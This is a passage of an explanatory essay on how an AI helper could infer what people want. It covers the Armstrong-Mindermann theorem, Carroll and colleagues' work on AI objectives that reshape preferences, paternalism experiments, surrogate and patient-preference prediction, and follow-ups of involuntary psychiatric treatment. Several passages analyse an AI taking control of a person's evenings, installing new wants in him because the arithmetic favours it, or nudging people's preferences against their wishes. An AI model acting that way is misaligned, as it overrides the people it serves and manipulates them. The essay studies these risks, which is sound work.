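Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs *normative assumptions* about which wants are likely or what counts as roughly rational behavior. It can't derive these from observation alone. Some are hardly controversial. If people usually move toward what they want, the man isn't anti-rational, and if nearly everyone wants something, he probably has preferences. But deciding whether he is rational or weak-willed requires a view about whether an evening on the phone after work is a lapse, and reasonable people disagree about that.

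The theorem also applies to people judging each other. Since people's judgments often agree, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. An AI could use these assumptions, but it would have to decide whose to use, since Americans and Indians explain the same behavior differently. It would also have to decide when to ask, since in one experiment on the Allais reversals, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

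The theorem proves that an AI needs at least one assumption that doesn't come from its observations. It does not prove that the assumption must reflect the AI's own tastes, or that all assumptions are equally good. Christiano's ordinary helper needs to assume little more than that people who refuse usually mean it, while a helper that corrects people's lapses has to assume much more.

Looking inside a person's head might reduce the number of assumptions needed to infer their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but he has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want money and expect to win because the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Someone who could read the procedure in her head could see whether it used the cards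 or Bob's manner, provided they knew what each part of it represented. In a comment to Armstrong, the researcher Steven Byrnes guessed that Armstrong would say even a perfect brain model was not enough without some way to convert it into beliefs, preferences and biases.

Assuming that people are irrational also gives a helper a reason to take control. If it decides that the man is weak-willed, it can satisfy his supposed wants better by running his evenings for him. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an AI may even gain by overriding someone who is perfectly rational. Suppose it can achieve 10 points by his present wants, but thinks there is a 5 percent chance that whatever wants it installs in him are his real ones. It installs wants that are easy enough to satisfy to be worth 100 points, and serving them still achieves 6 points by his old wants. The expected value is

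0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 6 = 10.7,

so it changes him.

### How much stronger assumptions achieve

Later work examines what an AI can learn if it assumes people choose fairly well. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) assumes the AI also knows what each action leads to and how much the person discounts the future. Even then, the AI can identify the reward function only up to a *potential*, an amount attached to each situation that the person gains on entering it and loses on leaving.

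For example, suppose an AI credits a woman with 5 extra points when she pushes the kitchen door from the hall and deducts 5 when she pushes it from the kitchen. If she starts and ends each day in the hall, and we ignore discounting, the extra points cancel out. They give her no reason to behave differently, so her behavior can't show whether they are real. But if the AI installed a revolving door that always returned her to the hall, she would appear to gain 5 points with every push. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues more generally that a reward function inferred in one environment may no longer apply once the AI changes that environment.

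It is harder for an AI to infer what people want when it doesn't know what they believe. A man who saves nothing may not care about his old age, or may not expect to reach it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behavior alone can't identify a person's rewards, beliefs and discounting together. Researchers can sometimes learn one by making an assumption about another, such as that a player who is serving cares only about winning the game. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends this kind of analysis from an agent's rewards to its whole model of the world.

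Knowing something about the reward function in advance doesn't necessarily help much. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that such knowledge leaves its analysis largely unchanged. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) has a more modest goal. It assumes that some of the players are approximately optimal and looks for a reward function that would lead to roughly the same behavior as the true one. That may be enough to predict what people will do, but a helper couldn't use it to tell whether the man's weekday evenings are a mistake.

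### Wants that the AI can change

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows exactly what a person wants, and what they would want after any influence it might have on them. They still find no goal that works well in every case. They give each state of mind its own reward function and describe how the AI's actions move a person from one state to another. They call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no course of action is best according to every reward function that the person could come to have.

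Here is an example with invented numbers. A woman spends her evenings playing the violin. An AI can leave her alone for two months, or it can fill her evenings with easy videos, which she will come to love by the second month. By her original preferences, a month of violin is worth 6 and a month of videos is worth 1. By her changed preferences, the violin is worth 1 and the videos are worth 10.

- By her *initial* wants, leaving her alone scores 6 + 6 = 12 and changing her scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the AI should leave her alone.
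- By her *final* wants, leaving her alone scores 6 + 6 = 12, because she remains a violinist, and changing her scores 10 + 10 = 20. The AI should change her.
- By her wants *at each moment*, leaving her alone scores 6 + 6 = 12 and changing her scores 1 + 10 = 11. The AI should leave her alone.

If the AI plans for a third month and scores each moment by her wants at that moment, leaving her alone scores 18 and changing her scores 21, so the recommendation switches to changing her. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases with two reward functions and one irreversible change. If the changed wants allow a higher average score in the long run, an AI that scores this way will change the person once it plans far enough ahead. Planning only one step ahead does not reliably prevent this, because some influence, such as clickbait, raises the score immediately.

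They compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose wants count | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Changing wants when later satisfaction repays the cost |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Any influence that leaves the person approving |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locking those wants in, or pursuing them after the person has come to hate the result |
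| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Influence those wants favor, including some that the person later regrets |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if they develop as they would have without the AI | Often little beyond inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Whatever that set favors |
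| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Only acts at least as good as inaction by every set |

The initial-reward objective can harm people even though it gives no credit for satisfying new wants. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial wants will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

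The real-time objective can lead an AI to act against a person's preferences even when his ranking of its actions never changes. In another of the paper's examples, a person always prefers that the AI do nothing. In his original state, he scores inaction 5 and influence 0. In his influenced state, he scores them 25 and 20. Over two periods, doing nothing scores 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing him once and then stopping scores 0 + 25 = 25. The AI therefore influences him against his wishes, because he scores both actions higher once influenced.

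Carroll and colleagues give coherent extrapolated volition as an example of the privileged reward objective. This objective can avoid the problems of the others if somebody chooses the right reward function, but the mathematics doesn't determine which one is right. They illustrate this with two mathematically identical cases. In one, an AI could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he would be glad of the change. In the other, an AI could nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired, and she would be glad afterward. Many people would object to the first and approve of the second, so their reasons must depend on something the model leaves out.

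Carroll and colleagues proposed ParetoUD as a cautious alternative. It would protect the violinist because, judged by her original preferences, changing her gets a score of 2 and leaving her alone gets 12. It still allows some influence. If Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every possible Taylor thinks staying stuck is worst, the AI may encourage either career. But where possible selves disagree more sharply, ParetoUD often permits only inaction. It also requires a clear idea of what inaction is, which an AI that already runs people's lives may not have.

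These examples prove that each of the eight objectives gives bad or overly cautious results in some cases, but not that every possible objective would. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no definitive standard exists, though they note that people often help each other acceptably without one. Developers are already choosing among these objectives, sometimes without realizing it. Training a language model on people's ratings of finished answers resembles serving their final wants, and training a recommender system on engagement resembles serving their wants at each moment. *Constructive Alignment* concludes that alignment is underdetermined without assumptions about which of a person's changing preferences should count.

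### Counting only what people choose

A helper could avoid some of these assumptions by not trying to infer what a person wants. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a criterion that uses only choices. Under this criterion, one option is better than another for a person if she never chooses the second when the first is available. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* presents this as a way to respect people's choices without making assumptions about the objectives behind them that may be impossible to verify.

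The criterion can't rank options in a cycle. Suppose that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. If she were offered all three, A would rule out choosing B, B would rule out C, and C would rule out A. She would have nothing left to choose, which contradicts Bernheim and Rangel's assumption that she always chooses something.

This criterion helps with the woman who prefers the sea to the mountains, the mountains to the city, and the city to the sea. If she would pick the sea from all three, the criterion ranks the sea above the mountains and the mountains above the city. It leaves the sea and the city unranked, because she picks the city when those are the only two options but the sea when the mountains are also available. Unlike the method that infers her missing answers, the criterion gives the same result whatever order the questions come in.

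Bernheim and Rangel prove that their criterion is the most discerning one that never overrules a choice, but it leaves many comparisons undecided. If someone chooses one thing a day in advance and another when the moment comes, the criterion ranks neither above the other. They also discuss a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavor, but buys nothing when there are thirty. The criterion doesn't determine whether she is better off with the jam.

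Asking people which of their own choices should prevail doesn't settle the matter, because their answer is one more choice. Suppose the man with the phone asks on Sunday, away from the temptation, for a lock on weekday evenings. Giving that request priority over his choice on Monday evening requires a reason that his choices don't provide.

A helper using the criterion also has to decide what counts as the same option. If the helper treats the day of the week as a circumstance of the man's choice, the criterion doesn't rank the phone against the children, because he chooses each on some days. If the helper treats weekday and Saturday evenings on the phone as different options, the criterion ranks the phone as better for him on weekdays.

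Bernheim and Rangel allow a helper to disregard some choices, such as those made by people who misunderstood their options. In their example, American visitors to Britain step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know traffic comes from the right. Lonnie's choice of milk could be another case. Excluding such choices lets the criterion rank more options, but someone must decide which choices to exclude. Bernheim and Rangel want that person to cite evidence that the chooser's perception, memory or understanding went wrong.

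That safeguard would not protect the violinist. She chooses the violin before the AI changes her and videos afterward, and she understands her options both times. The criterion leaves the violin and videos unranked unless the helper excludes her later choices because of how she came to make them. Unlike ParetoUD, the criterion doesn't treat inaction as the default, so leaving them unranked doesn't require the AI to leave her alone. If Mara asks the helper at midnight to remove her grief and at noon to let her keep it, the criterion likewise leaves the two options unranked, and a helper that decides to wait needs some other reason, such as that removing her grief would be permanent.

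## Experiments on choosing for other people

Behavior alone can't reveal what people want, so every helper has to add some assumption, and human helpers often start from their own preferences. To find out how far they do this, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, gave 303 people in a Cologne laboratory control over the options of strangers. They called the people in control "choice architects" and the strangers "choosers".

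In each round, a choice architect saw three pairs of payments. One payment in each pair was due that day and the other half a year later, and taking more that day always meant getting less in total. In one round, the pairs were nothing now and €15 later, €2 now and €9 later, and €4 now and €2 later. The choice architect decided which pairs the chooser could pick from, and had to leave at least one.

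Choice architects earned the same whatever the chooser received. They could write him a message or put a warning beside an option, so they didn't need to remove an option just to express an opinion. Removing an option also couldn't spare the chooser temptation, because he ranked all three options without knowing which were available and then received the available one he had ranked highest.

In this example, 15 percent of choice architects withheld the mildly impatient option (€2 and €9), and 31 percent withheld the more impatient one (€4 and €2). Across four such menus, 45 percent of the architects set a minimum level of patience at least once, while 38 percent never removed anything. When they restricted a chooser, they said in 65 percent of cases that this was better for him and in 26 percent that it was worse. One explained, "I wanted to protect him from himself."

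Some choice architects might simply have enjoyed being in charge. To test this, Ambuehl and colleagues replaced the later payment with tokens, which they exchanged for money the same day at a rate only the chooser knew. Choice architects could still remove options, but they had no grounds for disapproving of what the chooser wanted. The share of rounds in which they restricted the chooser and called it helpful fell from 26 percent to 12 percent.

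### Disapproval of impatience

Economists often defend restrictions like these as a remedy for *present bias*, an excessive pull toward immediate rewards. Choice architects trying to protect choosers from that pull would have less reason to interfere if even the earlier payment was delayed. To test whether protection from present bias was their motive, Ambuehl and colleagues delayed every payment by a week in some rounds. Under the delay, choice architects chose more patiently for themselves and expected choosers to do the same, but they removed impatient options at least as often. This suggests that they disapproved of impatience in general.

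The choice architects did care how choosers felt about their own impatience. In other rounds, they learned whether the chooser described himself as patient or impatient and whether he was happy about it. On average, they let an impatient chooser who was happy about it take about €0.31 more right away than one who often regretted his decisions. This is a small step toward serving the wants people endorse, but many choice architects still restricted the happy chooser.

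A helper can project either her mistakes or her ideals onto others. If she projects her mistakes, she tries to save others from lapses she regrets in herself, as when a smoker who wishes she could quit supports a tobacco tax. If she projects her ideals, she holds others to the standards she aspires to, as when a nonsmoker supports the tax because she sees nothing good in smoking. Impatient people would restrict others' options the most if helpers project their mistakes, whereas patient people would do so if helpers project their ideals.

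Among choice architects who removed options, the most patient let choosers take about €1 less immediately than the least patient did. When they had to pick a single option for the chooser, the gap grew to about €1.60. It was just as large when Ambuehl and colleagues included the people who never removed options. Those people's views about what was good for choosers also followed their own tastes, but they did not impose them. Opinions about real policies fit the same pattern. Smokers in the German sample were less likely than nonsmokers to want a higher tobacco tax in Switzerland, where they would not have to pay it.

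Choice architects also wrongly believed that others choose much as they do, an error psychologists call the *false consensus effect*. The least patient architects expected choosers to take about €1.30 more right away than the most patient architects expected. As a result, patient architects did not realize that their stricter limits would overrule more people. Among those who removed options, 30 percent of the most patient quarter underestimated how many choosers their limits would affect, compared with 9 percent of the least patient quarter.

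Ambuehl and colleagues also tested whether information would correct this, by letting another 100 choice architects click a button to see what earlier choosers had picked. About 40 percent of those who removed options never clicked it. Having the button did not significantly reduce the false belief or the projection, but because many people never looked, this is weak evidence about what would have happened if everyone had seen the earlier choices.

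### When the helper knows what the person would want

In *Knowledge and Freedom*, Grossmann (2024) gave helpers the facts directly. The chooser in these experiments could take €15 for certain or enter a lottery with an 80 percent chance of €20 and a 20 percent chance of nothing. Helpers could let him choose or impose one of the two options. In an experiment with 600 helpers, 22 percent imposed an option when the chooser did not know the odds, and about 8 percent did when he knew them. In an earlier experiment with 300 helpers, interference fell as the chooser saw more sample draws.

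Grossmann told the helpers which option one chooser would have picked if he had known the odds. The chooser did not know them, but the helpers did not have to guess his informed preference. Of the 600 helpers, 188 imposed an option, and the rest let him choose without knowing the odds. Those who intervened were about 25 percentage points more likely to impose the €15 if the chooser would have wanted it, and about 13 points more likely if they wanted it themselves. The 13-point effect could be due to chance, but the sample was also too small to show that the chooser's preference mattered more than the helper's own.

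Helpers also leaned toward the safe option regardless of what either person preferred. When helper and chooser both wanted the €15, 43 of 54 helpers imposed it. When both wanted the lottery, only 12 of 23 helpers imposed it, and the other 11 denied it to the chooser. Grossmann suggests that these helpers may have feared being responsible if the chooser ended up with nothing.

Grossmann describes the helper's decision with a simple formula. Suppose a helper who prefers the €15 gives her own preference a weight of φ and believes there is a probability *q* that the chooser would prefer it too. She then values the two options at

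€15: φ + *q*(1 − φ)

lottery: (1 − *q*)(1 − φ).

Fitting this to the data, with some random error added, gave a φ of about one third. At that weight, the €15 scores higher whenever *q* is above one quarter, so she will impose her own favorite unless she is at least 75 percent sure that the chooser wants the other option. If she knows that he wants the lottery, *q* is 0 and the lottery scores two thirds to the €15's one third. If φ is above one half, the €15 scores higher even then, and telling her more about him would not change her choice.

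Helpers could also influence a chooser by keeping quiet. When Grossmann let them decide whether to tell a chooser the odds, about 80 percent told him. They were 13 percentage points less likely to do so if they thought not knowing would make him more likely to choose the option they preferred. Helpers who imposed an option were also about 30 percentage points less likely to tell him the odds.

### Relatives who speak for patients

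Experiments with a few euros are a poor guide to how people make decisions about someone else's life. When patients are too ill to decide about treatment, doctors usually turn to a relative or another surrogate, who under the *substituted judgment* standard should decide as the patient would have. Because unconscious patients can't say what they want, researchers ask patients hypothetical questions while they are well and have surrogates guess the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes an analysis that pooled 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 scenarios, most of them about life-saving treatment. Surrogates guessed correctly 68 percent of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better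 than those assigned by law.

In the dementia studies reviewed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, surrogates were similarly accurate, with a median of 71 percent. The evidence is mixed on whether talking beforehand helps. The pooled analysis found no significant benefit, and *I Wish I Knew* concludes that formal or informal planning does not easily improve accuracy. But in one of the dementia studies, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate, and in another, accuracy improved after surrogates listened to the patient talk about her values.

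Even these percentages can flatter surrogates, because many questions have a popular answer. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Surrogates were right 96 percent of the time, but 97.5 percent of patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always said yes would have done better. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called *kappa*, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Since 97.5 percent of surrogates also said yes, chance alone would produce agreement in 0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 95.1 percent of cases, and

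kappa = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18.

For one of the other scenarios, kappa was slightly below zero.

Some of the errors come from projection. Older couples in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own. Different attitudes to risk may have caused part of the mismatch, much as Grossmann's helpers leaned toward the safe payment. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, October 2026) reported on a study in which surrogates' own values and their assumptions about life with dementia seemed to affect whether they recommended life-sustaining treatment.

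Other surrogates decide by what is good for the patient instead of trying to predict what she would choose. In one study cited in *Prediction of life-story narrative*, 78 percent of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on her preferences. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient. Twenty-one supported the idea of software that would predict what the patient wanted. The other five said they would not use it, because they had decided by the patient's best interests. Some supporters also thought that the surrogate, not the patient's preferences, should determine how to decide.

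### Software that predicts what patients want

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a 2014 proposal by Annette Rid and David Wendler to survey many people about their treatment preferences and use traits such as age, education and religion to predict what an incapacitated patient would want. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) tested a version of this on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people, predicting whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another added the kind of information found in medical records, and a third added details of personal preferences. The best result was 70.6 percent, and all three models did better than the participants' partners.

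A model like this avoids projection, but it can make a similar mistake by predicting that a patient wants what people like her usually want. It will tend to be wrong about patients who are unusual for their group, such as a seemingly devout woman who has quietly lost her faith. Personalized predictors are meant to avoid this by learning from the patient's own choices or words.

Language models can predict patients' treatment choices to some extent. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4, now an old model, sample choices from 50 simulated cancer patients who had to trade survival against health limitations and cost. With 28 examples from a patient, it predicted that patient's other choices about 70 percent of the time. When the researchers varied the number of examples, accuracy rose from 53 percent with five to 64 percent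 with ten and then leveled off. In a later study, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues simulated 605 patients deciding whether to accept a donated kidney. GPT-4 was right 75.5 percent of the time after seeing one earlier choice and 80 percent after seeing five. The researchers generated both sets of patients from real people's answers, but a statistical model produced the kidney patients' choices, and real people's choices may be less regular.

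*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found much less learning. It gave language models 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, but these examples barely improved their predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 82 percent of the time, so the examples contained enough information to do better. A team at the National University of Singapore is building a predictor that shows which of a person's values each suggestion is based on, so that users can dispute it. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7 percent agreement between participants and an early prototype.

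Most of these scores measure how well a system predicts the answers people give, or would give, while they can still decide. A system could predict every answer correctly without solving the problem Margo's doctors face, because it would be predicting what she wanted before her dementia.

### Ignorance and disapproval in an AI

In Grossmann's formula, better prediction changes *q*, the helper's estimate of what the person wants, but not φ, the weight she gives her own preference. A powerful AI would probably be far better than a spouse at predicting what someone wants. It could check what most people choose, which many choice architects didn't bother to do, and it wouldn't have to assume that everyone resembles it. If human projection came only from ignorance, we would have good reason to expect less of it from such an AI.

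But the experiments suggest that much of it comes from disapproval. When choice architects had no grounds for disapproving of what choosers wanted, they interfered less than half as often, even though they still didn't know exactly what that was. This measure counts only restrictions they called helpful. The five surrogates who preferred to go by best interests would not have used even a perfect prediction. An AI that understood people completely could likewise think their preferences were poor.

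Caring only slightly about humans would not prevent this. An AI might spend a billionth of its resources on people and, within that billionth, give its own ideas of a good life a weight well above one half. This is Soares's worry about the fish, since he would rather teach the fish friendship than satisfy their preferences. The choice architects were in a somewhat similar position, since they neither gained nor lost anything by interfering. Nearly half of them still set a minimum level of patience.

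These results are only weak evidence against Christiano's picture of ordinary helpers, who ask first and stop when people object. Choice architects could not talk with choosers or hear a refusal, and the stakes were a few euros. Most left the chooser some choice, and those who learned that the chooser was content with his impatience left him more. People who would withhold €4 from a stranger might never impose something he considered as bad as death. The results are more worrying for the hope of a good future, because a helper could overrule people in many small ways and sincerely believe that it was helping.

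The experiments also don't show how large φ would be in an AI. Human ideals about patience come from human lives, and an AI could have stronger ideals about how people should live, stranger ones, or none. Researchers can at least test present systems by telling them what a person wants and checking whether their advice changes. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) does this with GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. It adds different patient statements to the same medical case, for example that quality of life matters more than length of life. It then asks each model for a recommendation and whether the patient's values influenced it. This kind of test is most informative when no treatment is medically best. According to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, the right choice then depends on how the patient weighs the risks and benefits. A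 model that gave every patient the same advice would therefore be replacing the patients' weighing with its own.

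## Follow-up studies of people who were overruled or who adapted

Patients with advanced dementia may never be able to judge the choices their relatives made for them, but people detained in a psychiatric hospital can often judge their doctors' decision within months. *Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, 2026) describes a "thank you" theory of involuntary treatment, which holds that coercion can be justified if a patient needs treatment, has lost the capacity to decide about it, and approves of the coercion after regaining that capacity. This is a clinical version of subsequent consent, and researchers have measured how often patients give it.

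### How many patients approve

The psychiatrist Stefan Priebe led a study of patients admitted to hospital involuntarily in 11 European countries between 2003 and 2005. Researchers interviewed 2,326 of them in their first week. One month and three months after admission, they asked the patients to rate their admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). At one month, 55 percent gave a score above 5, and at three months 63 percent did. Another 11 percent chose exactly 5 at three months, so about a quarter thought their admission was more wrong than right.

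Approval at three months ranged from 46 percent at the Swedish site to 86 percent at the Italian one. Differences in patients' diagnoses, symptoms and social circumstances did not explain the variation. The researchers compared the countries' laws on seven protections for patients, such as guaranteed legal support. Germany had all seven and 70 percent approval, while England had one and 54 percent. But Italy, with the highest approval, had only three, and Sweden, with the lowest, had five. Patients in different countries may also have different expectations or use rating scales differently.

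Only half of the 4,651 eligible patients took part. Some had already left, some were too unwell and 826 refused. By three months, 1,497 were still rating their admission, and about 943 of them approved. Nobody knows what the other 829 would have said, so the share of the original 2,326 who approved could be as low as

943 / 2,326 ≈ 41 percent

or as high as

(943 + 829) / 2,326 ≈ 76 percent.

The patients who stayed in the study resembled the original group in age, diagnosis and initial symptoms, which makes the extremes less likely. But the researchers could not check whether the angriest patients were the ones who left.

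Priebe's team also followed patients in 22 English hospitals. Of 1,570 eligible patients, 778 gave a first interview. A year later, 396 gave another, and 40 percent of them thought their detention had been justified. At three months, half of the patients in 20 English hospitals had approved of their detention. Approval therefore may not keep rising as people recover, although the two figures come from different sets of respondents.

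Patients who were more satisfied with their treatment in the first week were more likely to approve of their admission a year later. Each extra point on a ten-point satisfaction scale was associated with 27 percent higher odds of approval, while diagnosis and the severity of symptoms made no significant difference. When a patient says her detention was right, she may partly be judging how the staff treated her. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* is consistent with this explanation. Across ten European countries, 57.7 percent of patients who had received forced medication approved of their admission at three months, compared with 64.6 percent of those who had not. The paper's data seem to overlap heavily with those of the 11-country study, so the paper's overall approval rate of 62.6 percent is not independent confirmation.

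Other studies have produced very different numbers. *Coercion in psychiatric care* cites a review in which between 33 and 81 percent of patients later regarded their admission as justified or their treatment as beneficial, depending on how researchers worded the question and when they asked it. Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025), in *Involuntay hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, interviewed nine Danish patients with schizophrenia, and none thought their admission had been entirely necessary. They described having been angry, stressed or even well at the time, rather than psychotic. Their doctors might attribute this to a lack of insight, but doctors can't learn from patients' objections if they explain all of them that way.

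### What patients mean when they approve

People can agree that treatment was necessary without being glad of it. In *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, two thirds of South African patients recognized at discharge that they had needed to be in hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased about it. Participants in *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* had a poor opinion of inpatient care overall, yet many later acknowledged it had been necessary. People can also agree with the decision but object to how it was carried out. In an older study that *Coercion in psychiatric care* describes, 51 percent of committed patients said they had been violated as a person during their care.

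Patients sometimes express approval because they are under pressure. *A qualitative meta-synthesis of service users' and carers' experiences of assessment* found that patients sometimes accepted detention to avoid conflict or the threat of coercion. *Satisfaction and Perceived Coercion in Voluntary Hospitalisations* notes that patients commonly agree to "voluntary" admission to avoid the stigma of a compulsory order. Patients who are still in hospital, or expect to return, also have a reason to tell interviewers what the staff would like to hear.

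Others take their opinion from the people around them. A patient quoted in *Clinical treatment interventions in personal recovery stories of patients* was glad of his forced admission and thought it could not have gone differently, but added, "If everyone says so, then who am I?" He may sincerely agree, but his agreement is not independent evidence that the others were right.

A team at the Maudsley Hospital in London tried to find out whether patients who approved of their treatment were fit to judge it. The researchers identified 115 patients who, on admission, lacked the capacity to make the main decision about their treatment, and saw 94 of them again at discharge or after a month, whichever came first. By then 35 had regained capacity, and 29 of those (83 percent) said that doctors had made the right decisions for them. Among the 49 who had not regained capacity but could answer, 20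 (41 percent) agreed.

This is the best support for the "thank you" theory, but the group is small, and the test of capacity may remove some of the dissenters. It considers whether a patient appreciates her condition, which roughly means accepting that what doctors tell her about her illness applies to her. Someone who still denies being ill is less likely to pass or to approve of her treatment. The patients who regained capacity had also got better, so they had more to be thankful for. The approval rate depends heavily on which patients are counted. Of the 84 who answered, 58 percent approved, but only 43 percent of the original 115 are known to have approved.

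### Asking before the next episode

People who have repeated episodes of illness can say in advance whether they want others to overrule them. A *self-binding directive* is a document in which someone asks for involuntary treatment in a future crisis, even if they refuse it then. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 932 people with bipolar disorder, most of them in Britain. Of these, 77 percent thought such directives were a good idea, as did 82 percent of the 565 who gave usable reasons.

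Of those in favor, 89 percent said illness distorted their thinking. One wrote of wanting to die only when depressed. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits, such as a lower risk of suicide. About half of the 65 opponents had practical worries, for example that a directive might be out of date when doctors used it. Forty percent thought their judgment during an episode was still valid, and one said mania made them happy and productive and that they did not want it treated. People who had been detained were no more likely to be opposed than others. Thirty-six percent of supporters had been detained, compared with 25 percent of opponents.

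The survey went to about 20,000 people on a charity's mailing list, and only 5.6 percent completed it. The question also began with the statement that some people thought self-binding was a good idea. Most respondents were presumably well when they answered, so, as in Margo's case, their answers do not establish which self should have authority.

More people like the idea of a directive than make one. In *Preparing for Mental Health Act reform*, Stephenson, Gergel and colleagues (2022) offered 36 people with bipolar disorder in London help with a crisis document that could include self-binding. Seventeen drafted one and 13 finished. The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding directives since 2008, but *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) reports that very few people complete them. The seven patients interviewed for the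 study, all of whom had directives, valued the control this gave them, and some also liked that doctors could step in before a patient became dangerous. But the researchers found these patients through professionals who worked with directives, so people who regretted theirs may have been less likely to take part.

*Ulysses looks back* follows one woman, whom it calls Jessica, through a whole episode. While well, she asked professionals to follow her plan if she later rejected it, and described this as "me being my best friend". At the first signs of relapse she still supported the plan. As her mania worsened, she said they should disregard it because she had been depressed when she wrote it. Her claim was plausible, since the team had stopped an early drafting session because she was depressed and resumed only when she was better. Doctors detained her. Almost a year later, when she had recovered,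 she said they should have followed the plan and that she wanted to keep it.

Jessica's approval afterwards is more informative than a patient's thanks alone because she had asked for the intervention beforehand, so the treatment can't have created her opinion. But Stephenson and colleagues chose her case partly because she was keen to publish it, and they don't report what happened to anyone who changed their mind permanently. Only two of the 13 or more professionals she dealt with during the crisis used her document to plan her treatment. In England and Wales, such a directive is still a request that officials may decline. A new law will require health bodies to tell patients about advance choice documents, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026).

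### Adapting to disability

Some patients have to judge a treatment that left them alive but disabled. *Spontaneous intracerebral hemorrhage* reports that 52 of the 58 patients or proxies who answered approved, in retrospect, of surgery for bleeding in the brain. This included 44 of the 50 answering about a patient who had left hospital badly disabled. All 27 patients who answered for themselves approved, compared with 25 of the 31 relatives and other proxies. The proxies may have underestimated the patients' quality of life, or the patients they answered for may have been worse off.

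To measure adaptation, researchers need to know how satisfied people were before they became disabled. In 2007, the psychologist Richard Lucas used long-running surveys to follow 679 people in Germany and 272 in Britain from before they became disabled until several years afterward. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.4 and 1.27 standard deviations, a moderate to large drop, and recovered little. The following year, the economists Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee estimated from British data that people regained roughly 30 to 50 percent of the satisfaction they had lost, with less recovery after severe disabilities. The two studies differ on how much people recover, but neither supports the popular idea that they soon return to their earlier level of satisfaction.

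Outsiders tend to make the opposite mistake and expect sick or disabled people to be less happy than they are. In 2005, Jason Riis, George Loewenstein and colleagues asked kidney patients on dialysis to record their moods repeatedly over a week. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy than healthy people, although healthy people expected them to be. This can be consistent with Lucas's result, because mood and life satisfaction are different. In *Do psychosocial factors modify the negative association between disability and life satisfaction*, Puvill, Kusumastuti and colleagues (2019) studied 66,561 older Europeans and stress that life satisfaction varies widely among disabled people. A helper who knew only that someone was disabled would therefore know little about how satisfied she was with her life.

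Deaths can make a group appear to adapt when nobody has. *Subjective Well-Being and Active Life Expectancy in Japan* followed older people from 1999 to 2009 and found that those dissatisfied with life died more often between interviews. Suppose 60 of 100 disabled people are satisfied, and 6 of the satisfied and 12 of the dissatisfied die before the next interview. The satisfied share rises from 60 percent to 54 / 82 ≈ 66 percent, although no survivor has changed her mind. Researchers can avoid this by comparing each survivor only with her own earlier answers.

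That comparison still assumes that people use the rating scale the same way each time. A woman might rate her life 7 before an injury, 5 just after it and 6 three years later. She seems to have recovered half of her loss, but she may now give a 6 to a life she would once have rated 5, because she compares herself with other people in her rehabilitation group. Researchers could ask her to rate her old life again. If she now gives it an 8, the gap between her old life and her current one is still two points, though she may be remembering her old life as better than it was.

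### When options open up

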